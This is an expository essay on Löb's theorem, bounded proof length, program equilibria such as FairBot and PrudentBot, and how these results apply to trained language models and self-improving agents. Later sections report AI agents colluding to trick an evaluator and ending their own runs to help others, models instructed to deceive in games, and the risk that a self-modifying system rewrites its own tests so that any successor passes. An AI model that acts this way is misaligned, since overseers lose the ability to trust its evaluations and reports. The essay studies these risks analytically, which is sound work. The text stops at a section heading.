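Neither version changes classical logic. An oracle is a mathematical function from queries to probabilities, and standard set theory proves that reflective ones exist. Every sentence about what a program does with the oracle is either true or false, including the sentence that the contrary program outputs 1 with probability one half. That program takes the place of the liar sentence. Its output varies from run to run, but each run outputs exactly one of 0 and 1. Löb's theorem still holds for any formal system that reasons about the oracle. The agents avoid it because they choose by querying the oracle about outcomes instead of searching for proofs. If the dam program had to prove that its approximate oracle was accurate enough before opening a gate, the usual limits on proof would apply again.

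The agents also inherit the weaknesses of Nash equilibrium. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always better than cooperating, so the oracle has no tie to break and both agents defect. Fallenstein confirmed this in reply to the same commenter and added that it was not meant as a desirable feature. No opponent can exploit such an agent in that game, but two such agents do worse than two programs that cooperate after finding short proofs about each other.

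## Searching only for proofs of bounded length

A program that looks only for proofs up to a fixed length always finishes its search. It also seems at first to escape Löb's theorem, because PA proves every sentence of the form □ₖA → A, where □ₖA means "A has a proof of at most k characters". If A has such a proof, PA proves A and therefore the implication. If A has none, PA can prove that by checking every string of up to k characters, and the implication follows because its first half is false.

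The dam program could therefore trust a helper with the same axioms, as long as the helper's proofs stay below a limit such as a million characters. But to justify that trust, the program has to find a proof of Safe itself if one exists within the limit, and list every string of up to a million characters if none does. Once proofs have a length limit, the main question is how long a proof of the agent's own reliability has to be.

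### The length of a proof of bounded consistency

Let Con(n) be the statement that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most n characters. PA can prove Con(n) by checking every string of at most n characters, but the length of that proof is exponential in n. In the 1980s, Pavel Pudlák found a proof whose length is bounded by a polynomial in n. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed length, and no sentence in a proof of at most n characters is longer than n characters. With this partial truth predicate, PA can show that the axioms in such a proof are true and that each step preserves truth, so the proof cannot end in 0 = 1.

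Harvey Friedman found a lower bound. For some positive ε, every proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε characters once n is large. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that the argument uses a bounded version of Gödel's sentence, δ(m), which amounts to "I have no proof of at most m characters". In outline:

1. If δ(m) had a proof that short, PA could check the proof and so prove ¬δ(m). The two proofs together would be a contradiction of at most mᶜ characters, for some fixed c.
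2. PA can carry out step 1 itself, so it has a short proof that Con(mᶜ) implies δ(m).
3. If PA is consistent, δ(m) is true, so every proof of it has more than m characters. A proof of Con(mᶜ) must have almost as many, because a short addition turns it into a proof of δ(m).
4. If n is mᶜ, a proof of Con(n) therefore needs about n^(1/c) characters.

The bound shows how much self-trust would shorten proofs. If PA could prove "for every n, Con(n)", it could prove each case by substituting a number for n, which takes only about log n characters to write. These proofs would eventually be far shorter than the bound of n^ε allows, and *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) points out that Gödel's second theorem follows. For n = 10¹⁰⁰, an agent with self-trust would need one fixed proof and perhaps a few hundred more characters. Without self-trust, it would need about 10⁵⁰ characters if ε were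 one half.

Because the upper bound is polynomial, an agent can still establish limited trust in an equal. Suppose the helper's proofs have up to a million characters, and a proof of Con(n) takes n² characters. The dam program would have to write 10¹² characters, as many as in a million of the helper's longest proofs. It could then approve the helper in advance for guarantees that something never happens, because consistency is enough to justify trusting those. The limit n must be large enough to fit both the helper's proof and a record of the simulation up to any failure.

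Trusting a stronger successor seems to require much longer proofs. Let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PA can prove that PA+1 has no contradiction of up to n characters, but the only known general method is a brute-force check whose length is exponential in n. Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial-length proofs exist. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives polynomial-length proofs for a theory between the two, PA plus a weakened consistency statement that PA still cannot prove. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a sceptic who accepts only a weak system and doubts PA. If conjectures of this kind are true, any proof she accepted would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so it might not persuade her to stop looking for a contradiction.

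### A proof for each derivation

PA can also prove that a certain program, given any n, writes out a correct proof of Con(n). *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) shows that even a very weak arithmetic can verify this, and that the program runs in polynomial time. Sergei Artemov argues that a result of this kind already proves PA consistent.

Artemov (2024) writes in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that Hilbert saw consistency as an infinite series of statements, "D is free of contradictions", one for each derivation D. A proof of the series consists of an operation that turns any D into a proof that D is free of contradictions, and a proof that the operation always works. Artemov calls this a selector proof, and gives one for PA that can be formalised in PA.

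Gödel's second theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the single sentence "for every D, D is free of contradictions". In *The Provability of Consistency*, Artemov argues that this sentence distorts the original notion of consistency. Hilbert was asking about real derivations, but in a nonstandard model "every D" also includes infinite numbers that code no derivation anyone could write. Artemov adds that mathematicians already use selector proofs tacitly.

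Willard calls the result very useful but "not a panacea", because it replaces the single theorem Hilbert wanted with an infinite collection of theorems. *Provability of Consistency* (2026), which develops Artemov's approach, shows that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. A critic could also object that having a selector proves little by itself, because Weaver's argument by cases already yields a trivial one. PA can verify that this selector never fails, but only because an inconsistent PA would prove every D harmless. A selector that uses a partial truth predicate is more informative, since it shows that each line of D is true.

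*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) notes an upper limit on Artemov's programme. Suppose PA has a selector proof that a theory T is consistent, but some derivation D in T ends in 0 = 1. PA can check D, and the selector supplies a PA proof that D does not end in 0 = 1, so PA would be inconsistent. PA+1 can follow this reasoning and conclude that T is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem T cannot be PA+1 or anything stronger. Below that limit, Gadsby finds infinitely many sound theories stronger than PA whose consistency has a selector proof in PA.

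The dispute over what "consistency" should mean matters little to an agent. The dam program has to approve derivations before its helper produces them, but a selector can only work on a derivation it is given. PA proves that, for every derivation D, PA can prove D harmless. To conclude that every D is harmless, PA would need the soundness schema, so this is the same failure of reflective coherence that Weaver describes.

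### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Since PA proves every sentence of the form □ₖA → A, Löb's theorem can't hold unchanged for bounded proofs. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, proved a version that keeps track of length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a computable length limit that increases with k. The theorem concerns the sentence

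for every k above k₁, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

If S proves this sentence for some k₁, there is a number k₂ such that S proves p(k) for every k above k₂.

The limit f(k) must eventually exceed every fixed multiple of log k if S can verify a proof in a number of characters proportional to the proof's length. The theorem also covers systems that need more characters, e(n), to verify a proof of n characters. For these systems, f(k) must outgrow e(c log k) for every constant c.

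The argument follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem and counts characters along the way. Let g(k) be a small fixed fraction of f(k). The diagonal lemma supplies a formula L(k) with

L(k) ↔ (□_g(k) L(k) → p(k)).

1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. S can verify it, which gives a proof of □_g(k) L(k) that is longer only by a constant factor. Together with L(k) and the equivalence, this yields a proof of p(k). If g is a small enough fraction of f, everything fits within f(k) characters.
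2. S can therefore prove that □_g(k) L(k) implies □_f(k) p(k), which implies p(k) by the hypothesis. By the equivalence, S has proved L(k) for all large k at once.
3. That proof has a fixed length N. Substituting a particular k gives a proof of L(k) with about N + C log k characters, for some constant C. Since g(k) outgrows this, the proof fits within g(k) characters for every k above some k₂, and S can verify that it does.
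4. S has now proved □_g(k) L(k) for every k above k₂. By step 2, it has also proved p(k).

Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* explains why Pudlák's earlier results were not enough. The statements that matter for programs often mention the limit on the length of their own proofs, so they change when the limit changes.

The same counting for a single sentence A shows why limited trust can take a long proof to justify. If S has a proof of □ₖA → A whose length in characters is a small enough fraction of k, then A has a proof of roughly the same length. The dam program therefore can't find a short argument for trusting long proofs of Safe unless Safe has a short proof.

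Limiting proof length also doesn't fix the self-referential rule that made the program open every gate. Under that rule, an action is OK if it is safe or provably OK. If the program considers only proofs of at most k characters, the rule still implies □ₖOK(a) → OK(a) for every k. By Critch's theorem, a program with a large enough k again proves every action OK.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected that the threshold in the preprint, Critch (2016), might be a nonstandard number, larger than every ordinary natural number. PA has nonstandard models, and an agent reasoning in PA can't rule out that it is working in one. The theorem would still hold, but no program anyone could run would be above the threshold.

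Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, restate the published theorem to make explicit that k₂ is a natural number chosen outside the proof system. The proof justifies this because k₂ depends only on f and on constants such as N and C, which come from texts of finite length. Stevens's worry would apply if the theorem were only that S proves some threshold exists.

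### FairBot

Critch applied the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. FairBotₖ searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

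Two copies of FairBot seem to be stuck, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% guessed that the search would end without a proof and the program would defect.

Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. This follows from the code, so S proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. By Critch's theorem, with k itself as the length limit, S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, and the two copies cooperate. Mutual defection doesn't arise in the same way because the program never searches for a proof of defection.

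Two FairBots can cooperate without being identical. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied versions with no limit on proof length, building on an unpublished proof by Vladimir Slepnev. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, so □B → A and □A → B. A proof of "A and B" would contain proofs of both, so □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and Löb's theorem gives A ∧ B. This works even if the programs use different programming languages or, within limits, different axioms. Bounded FairBots with different limits also cooperate if both limits are large enough, given a small allowance for the length of the opponent's code.

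A defector can't exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If the opponent always finishes its computation, this protection requires only that S is consistent. When such an opponent defects, S can prove that it defects by following the computation, so S would be inconsistent if it also proved that the opponent cooperates. A FairBot that used one of Priest's inconsistent arithmetics would lose this protection, since the arithmetic might prove both that the opponent cooperates and that it defects.

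Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also shows. A designer who replaced one with another program could not get 3 points, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

FairBot does less well against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. FairBot easily proves that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too and gets 2 points instead of the 3 it would get by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, and illustrate it with a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate into something dangerous but almost certainly won't, so in a sense it cooperates whatever the person does. Nobody would infect their friends to repay it. The example shows that an agent shouldn't treat every harmless process as a partner, but not how it should treat a cooperator whose interests matter.

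### PrudentBot and other modal agents

PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to correct this flaw, cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, and FairBot passes it. The table shows the points the program on the left gets against each opponent. It includes CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

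| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All of these except CliqueBot are modal agents. A modal agent's choice depends only on which statements it can prove about how its opponent behaves towards it or towards simpler modal agents. The logic of provability, GL, determines the outcome between any two modal agents, and a program can calculate that outcome without searching for proofs.

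The calculation goes through a series of levels. At level 0, every search succeeds. At each higher level, a search in PA succeeds if its target statement holds at every lower level, and a search in PA+1 succeeds if its target statement holds at every lower level except level 0. The actions eventually stop changing, and the programs take those final actions. C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and the first program's action is listed first.

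| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |

The third row shows why the second test uses PA+1. At level 0, PrudentBot cooperates even with DefectBot. If both tests used PA, that entry would make two PrudentBots fail each other's second test at every later level, so they would defect. Proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that PA never proves that DefectBot cooperates. This amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which PA+1 can do but PA can't.

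PrudentBot also needs the reference to a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that any modal agent that considers only its opponent's behaviour towards itself, and provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with CooperateBot. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot will find a proof of this and cooperate. A test that depends only on what is provable then can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

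No modal agent is best against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with exactly those programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they found no nontrivial definition of optimality that excludes them.

They expected all their theorems to hold for programs with suitable length limits. Critch and colleagues are more cautious, and list the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. To prove that an opponent with limit k defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove roughly Con(k). Friedman's and Pudlák's bounds imply that this takes at least k^ε characters in PA, so the second search may need a much larger limit than the first. In PA+1, about log k characters are enough.

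### A lenient program that defects against itself

Critch and colleagues also studied programs that cooperate by default. CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection") cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect. It never exploits a cooperating program, since it defects only against programs that defect. It seems more cooperative than FairBot, and one might expect two copies to cooperate because neither would find a proof that the other defects.

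Two copies of CUPODₖ defect against each other if k is large enough. Let p(k) be "CUPODₖ defects against CUPODₖ". A short proof of p(k) would make the program defect, so □ₖp(k) → p(k), and Critch's theorem applies exactly as it did to FairBot. Against a copy of itself, each program therefore takes the action it is designed to take on finding a proof, which is cooperation for FairBot and defection for CUPOD.

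Conditional tests have the same effect. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other, and CIMCIC also cooperates with FairBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It defects against itself and CUPOD.

The result still holds with some randomness. Suppose a version of FairBot cooperates with probability q after proving that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, that is at least 80%, or 81% with independent choices.

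Critch and colleagues left three matches open because each seems to require one program to prove that another's search fails. The level method settles all three for versions without a length limit.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 and above |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot and CUPOD | C, D | D, C |
| CIMCIC and CUPOD | C, D | D, C |
| FairBot and DIMCID | C, D | D, D |

The first row is consistent with their conjecture that FairBot exploits CUPOD. It doesn't prove the conjecture for bounded programs, because a bounded program's success also depends on whether each proof fits within the length limit.

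FairBot rewards only cooperation that it can verify, which Critch and colleagues call legible cooperation. They note that FairBot doesn't reward a program that would cooperate if the program's code is too tangled for FairBot to prove this within its limit on proof length. FairBot does cooperate with the broad class of opponents that cooperate whenever they can easily verify that the other side will.

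### The time a search takes

These theorems are about which proofs exist, and finding them is a separate problem. The programs that Critch and colleagues describe try every string in alphabetical order. If proofs could be up to 1,000 characters long, with 100 printable characters to choose from, FairBot would have to check all 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, and the shorter ones, before defecting against DefectBot.

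A better search might be much faster, but there is probably a limit to the improvement. Deciding whether a sentence has a proof of at most n characters is NP-complete, if we measure the time against n and the length of the sentence. The problem is in NP because a program can check a proposed proof quickly, and it is among the hardest problems in NP because we can translate the others into it. For example, 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given list of simple conditions. The statement that such an assignment exists has a short proof exactly when it is true, since the assignment is the main part of the proof. A polynomial-time method for finding short proofs would therefore show that P = NP, which is an open question.

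Researchers often relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT with n variables requires time exponential in n. Combined with a compact translation from 3-SAT into proof search, the hypothesis implied that proof search takes nearly exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so these lower bounds have lost their support.

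Proof search remains NP-complete despite the refutation, and even a subexponential algorithm can be too slow to use. One that took 2^√n steps would need more than 10³⁰⁰ steps for a proof of a million characters. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT may also speed up proof search by less than it speeds up 3-SAT, because translating a search into 3-SAT can require more variables than the proof has characters. The refutation does not affect the bounds of Friedman and Pudlák or Critch's theorem, which concern the length of proofs and do not depend on how long it takes to find them.

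NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the case of two FairBots is not among them. Critch's theorem holds whatever order the programs search in, so a designer can have them try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, and they then cooperate in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that FairBots using heuristic search in existing proof software could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave open how much the two programs could differ.

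A program could also ask its opponent to supply the proof, much as Fallenstein and Soares's agent checks proofs from its untrusted suggester. This works for FairBot, which can safely defect if no valid proof arrives, but not for CUPOD, because an opponent that plans to defect has no reason to send a proof that it will.

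## What carries over to trained models

Every agent described so far has an exact specification. Its designer chose its axioms, decision rule or method of setting prices, and the theorems follow from those choices. A trained model, such as a large language model, has no such specification. Developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until a neural network predicts text well. They then adjust the weights further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. The resulting model can write out the proof of Löb's theorem, but its answers don't have to follow from any list of axioms.

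A sceptic can argue that the theorems therefore have no bearing on trained models. Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, and a language model can say that all its conclusions are true without proving anything. But in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch suggests that Löb's theorem is one case of a "fixed-point-finding phenomenon" that could also appear in neural networks designed for abstract reasoning, though he concedes that this is much harder to make precise.

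Neither view fits every result, because the results have different premises.

| Result | What it requires | Does a trained model meet the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| A contradiction entails every sentence | Beliefs that include all their classical consequences | No |
| Löb's theorem | Fixed axioms, and conclusions reached only by proof | No, but a proof checker used with the model does |
| No perfect self-prediction | Behaviour that can depend on the prediction | Yes |
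| A logical inductor's trust in its later prices | Prices that respond to new theorems and to traders forever | Not if its weights are fixed |
| Cooperation between FairBots | Programs that search for proofs about each other | Only if the model writes such a program |
| Consistent mutual prediction | Bayesian learning, with the truth among the hypotheses | At best approximately |

### Contradiction without collapse

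An experiment designed for another purpose shows how often some models contradict themselves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string and asked again. Renaming doesn't change what a program does, so a consistent model would give the same answer both times.

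| Model | Correct with original names | Correct with meaningless names | Minimum number of changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 68.5% | 49.8% | about 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 72.2% | about 23 |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% | about 8 |

The last column follows from the other two and is a minimum, because answers that changed from wrong to right would offset some that changed from right to wrong. Some changes may reflect randomness in how the models produce answers, and newer models may do better. But DeepSeek-V3 gave contradictory answers about at least 23 programs and still answered most questions correctly.

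This doesn't mean that the model uses a paraconsistent logic. Language models routinely use disjunctive syllogism and modus ponens, which the Logic of Paradox gives up. They avoid explosion because they never draw most of the consequences of what they say, which logicians call a lack of deductive closure, and because the two contradictory answers come from separate conversations, so the model doesn't reason from both together. A model that sees both answers may withdraw one, which is closer to Batens's adaptive logics than to accepting a glut.

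A model that survives its contradictions can still lose money because of them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit an arbitrageur could make from it. One version uses logarithmic scoring, in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a flood and also 0.7 to no flood. Whichever happens, its total score is ln 0.7 + ln 0.3, or about −1.56. An arbitrageur who gives each a probability of 0.5 scores 2 ln 0.5, or about −1.39, and so gains 0.17 for certain. For probabilities p and q, the largest gain an arbitrageur can guarantee is

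−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √(q(1 − p))),

which is zero only when p and q add up to 1.

The same work proposes a correction, ArbitrageForecaster, which replaces the model's forecast with the arbitrageur's. The corrected forecasts may still disagree. To correct the forecast for "no flood", the method also queries the model on its negation, "it is not the case that there will be no flood". If the model gives that sentence a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7, the corrected probabilities are 0.5 for a flood and about 0.56 for no flood. The arbitrageur's guaranteed profit falls from 0.17 to about 0.003. According to *Consistency Checks*, the method should work especially well for negation, since a double negation is likely to be very similar to the original sentence.

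The correction covers only a chosen list of checks, whereas a logical inductor eventually resists every efficient trader. A model with fixed weights and no correction fails even that weaker standard. If it gives the same two forecasts every day, a bookmaker can keep selling it both tickets and make unlimited profits without risk.

### Predicting oneself

Some limits on self-knowledge apply to any system that answers questions. If someone asks a model "Will you answer no to this question?", both yes and no are wrong. The argument doesn't depend on axioms or proofs, because the question is about the answer itself. A model that answers at random, like the program that contradicts a reflective oracle, can have an accurate probability for its answer, but whichever answer it gives is still wrong.

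Few useful questions have this form, but many forecasts affect what they predict. Suppose a model publishes the probability x that a road will be jammed, and drivers' responses make the true probability 0.9 − 0.5x. The only accurate forecast is 0.6. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an accurate forecast exists whenever the true probability depends continuously on the forecast. The same theorem is used to set a logical inductor's prices, and it applies however the forecaster reasons, which supports Critch's suspicion.

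However, a model may not find the accurate forecast. If developers retrain it each week to match last week's frequency of jams, a first forecast of 0.9 leads to 0.45, then 0.675, then 0.5625, and settles at 0.6. If drivers react more strongly, so that the true probability is 1.3 − 1.5x, the accurate forecast is 0.52. Starting from 0.5, the same retraining gives 0.55, 0.475 and 0.5875, moving further from 0.52 each time. The fixed-point theorem shows which forecasts could be accurate, but to predict what a model will forecast, we also need to know how it is trained.

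Experiments on self-knowledge address the more modest question of whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. In 2024 Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict properties of its own replies, such as their second character, and another to predict the same properties from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, and they remained accurate after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. It had this advantage only on simple tasks.

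In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can report their internal states. Lindsey found patterns of activity in a model that corresponded to particular concepts, added one of these patterns while the model processed unrelated text, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Newer models may perform differently, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

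The theorems on introspection concern agents whose axioms guarantee that they always know what they know. A model that detects one injected concept in five falls far short of this, and its failures come from its training, not from any paradox.

The self-trust theorem, by which a logical inductor learns to defer to its later prices, has a closer counterpart in trained models. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that models predicted more accurately what programs would do when asked to reason step by step. Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 79.7% on the programs with their original names. This gain is a good reason for such a model to trust its longer reasoning over its first answer on similar questions. But it is an average over one set of programs, and no theorem extends it to new subjects.

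### Reading each other's code

FairBot's cooperation depends on a proof about its opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied what language models do when they can write such programs themselves. Agents based on Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play a game in sets of ten rounds, and each program received its opponent's code as an input. After each set, the agents could read the opponent's last program and write a new one. Each match had ten sets, and the researchers ran each match ten times. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

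The researchers traced how each program used its opponent's code. The first programs relied on it most, and later ones used it much less. The agents still paid attention to each other: a language model judge classified only 9.9% of the programs from the second set onwards as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The agents read the code between sets, then wrote programs that responded mainly to the opponent's moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these programs became simpler over time, and many were variants of tit-for-tat.

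One agent used simulation in the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and one player's gain can lower the other's score. The agent's program simulated a greedy reply by the opponent to each possible move, then chose the move with the best result. Because it simulated a greedy player instead of the opponent's actual code, it avoided the endless chain of simulations that affects programs that run each other. The study did not use formal verification, so it doesn't show whether models can cooperate by proof.

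The agents instructed to avoid deception lost a few points to both of the other types. The researchers also used the average scores to model a population in which successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, agents that only maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either a cooperative population or a deceptive one could be stable.

Most of the cooperation in these games seems to come from reciprocity, which requires repeated play. FairBot matters most when the game has only one round and a program can't punish defection later. Testing that case would require single-round games with a new opponent each time.

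Real models also rarely see each other's full code or weights. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study partial transparency, in which each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. If the distribution identifies the opponent, this is the setting in which FairBot works, and if it is the same for every opponent, the players are playing the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In experiments with simple programs, greater transparency allowed equilibria with more cooperation, and more cooperation also emerged as successful programs became more common.

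Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger, because a model that monitors another could collude with it. They cite reports from 2026 in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. These reports show that trained agents can cooperate to their own detriment, but they don't show how. If training gave the agents all the same goal, they may not have been in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

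### Cooperation through resemblance

Two copies of a model might also cooperate because each expects the other to make the same choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and others, develops this idea for agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Most reinforcement learning treats an agent as separate from its environment, but an embedded agent considers possible universes that include itself. What it learns about its own choices can therefore change its beliefs about similar agents.

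Suppose an embedded agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the FairBot example. If it thinks the other player will make the same choice it does with probability s, it expects 2s points if it cooperates and s + 3(1 − s), or 3 − 2s, if it defects. Cooperation is better when s is above three quarters. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the action count, so the agent should defect whatever s is. Agents that use reflective oracles defect for the same reason.

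Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how it resembles the others. The proof requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true universe. The most general version uses a reflective oracle to meet this requirement, and gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. When two agents are similar, one program can describe much of both, so their universe tends to have a shorter description than one with two different agents. The agent therefore expects some resemblance before it has observed anything.

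Language models partly fit this description. They predict text that can include both their own actions and the responses to them, which is why the paper proposes embedded agents as a theoretical model of them. But the paper also notes that developers usually use the predictive model only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour based on past results instead of planning from predictions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that two copies of a language model will cooperate. Researchers could test whether they do by having a model play a single round and changing only what they tell it about the other player's weights.

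Resemblance also protects an agent less than FairBot's proofs do. An agent that cooperates when s is 0.9 expects to lose to one opponent in ten, and an opponent could imitate the agent to get it to cooperate.

### Self-modification without proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with tests because such proofs are impossible in practice, for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. For example, a new tool for running tests may help one programming agent and hinder another, depending on how developers trained the underlying model, and nobody has axioms from which to prove which will happen.

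Their system starts with one agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few descendants, but any agent may be chosen.
2. The parent studies records of its own performance, proposes an improvement and adds it to a copy of its code.
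3. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents try another 140.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% after 80 repetitions. Another run raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse both when the agent that made the changes stayed the same and when the archive kept only the latest working agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have missed that agent.

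Testing a successor's performance avoids the Löbian obstacle because the parent doesn't need to prove that its successor reasons soundly. The system can therefore accept successors that are at least as capable as their parents. However, testing doesn't guarantee how a successor will perform on untested cases. If a change introduces a fault that appears in one task out of a thousand, the probability that it appears in none of 200 independent test tasks is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

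Test scores are also noisy. If an agent solves half of 200 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the top score among many agents is probably partly luck. Zhang and colleagues have evidence that the improvement was real, because the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. But more programming tasks would not reveal changes in anything the tasks don't measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, which they ran in isolated environments with time limits.

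A Gödel machine's proof would cover only what the machine's axioms and utility function describe, but it would cover every case within those limits.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its tests or its method of choosing parents, which play the same role as the fixed checker in Fallenstein and Soares's design. Some other systems have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. If a system could rewrite its tests too, it could approve any successor by making the tests easy enough to pass, much as the self-referential rule let the dam program open every gate.

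*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. It judges an agent partly by the performance of all the agents descended from it. This recalls the procrastination paradox, in which every agent relies on a later one to press the button. But here an agent gets credit for what its descendants have actually done, so a branch in which no agent solves a task earns no credit.

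### A trusted checker for an untrusted reasoner

Proof remains practical when the model's output is a proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of results from an unreleased model. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers, about 45% of which came with code for Lean, a programming language and proof checker. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

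*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the rules of logic, usually by a computer because there are so many steps. *Lecture 14* (Subramanian, 2026) describes Lean's kernel as a small trusted program that checks proofs from untrusted sources. Because the kernel examines every step, it can check a proof even if the model that wrote it is inconsistent or dishonest. The dam program could use its helper in the same way, as long as the helper sent the whole proof of Safe.

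#### What the checker doesn't check

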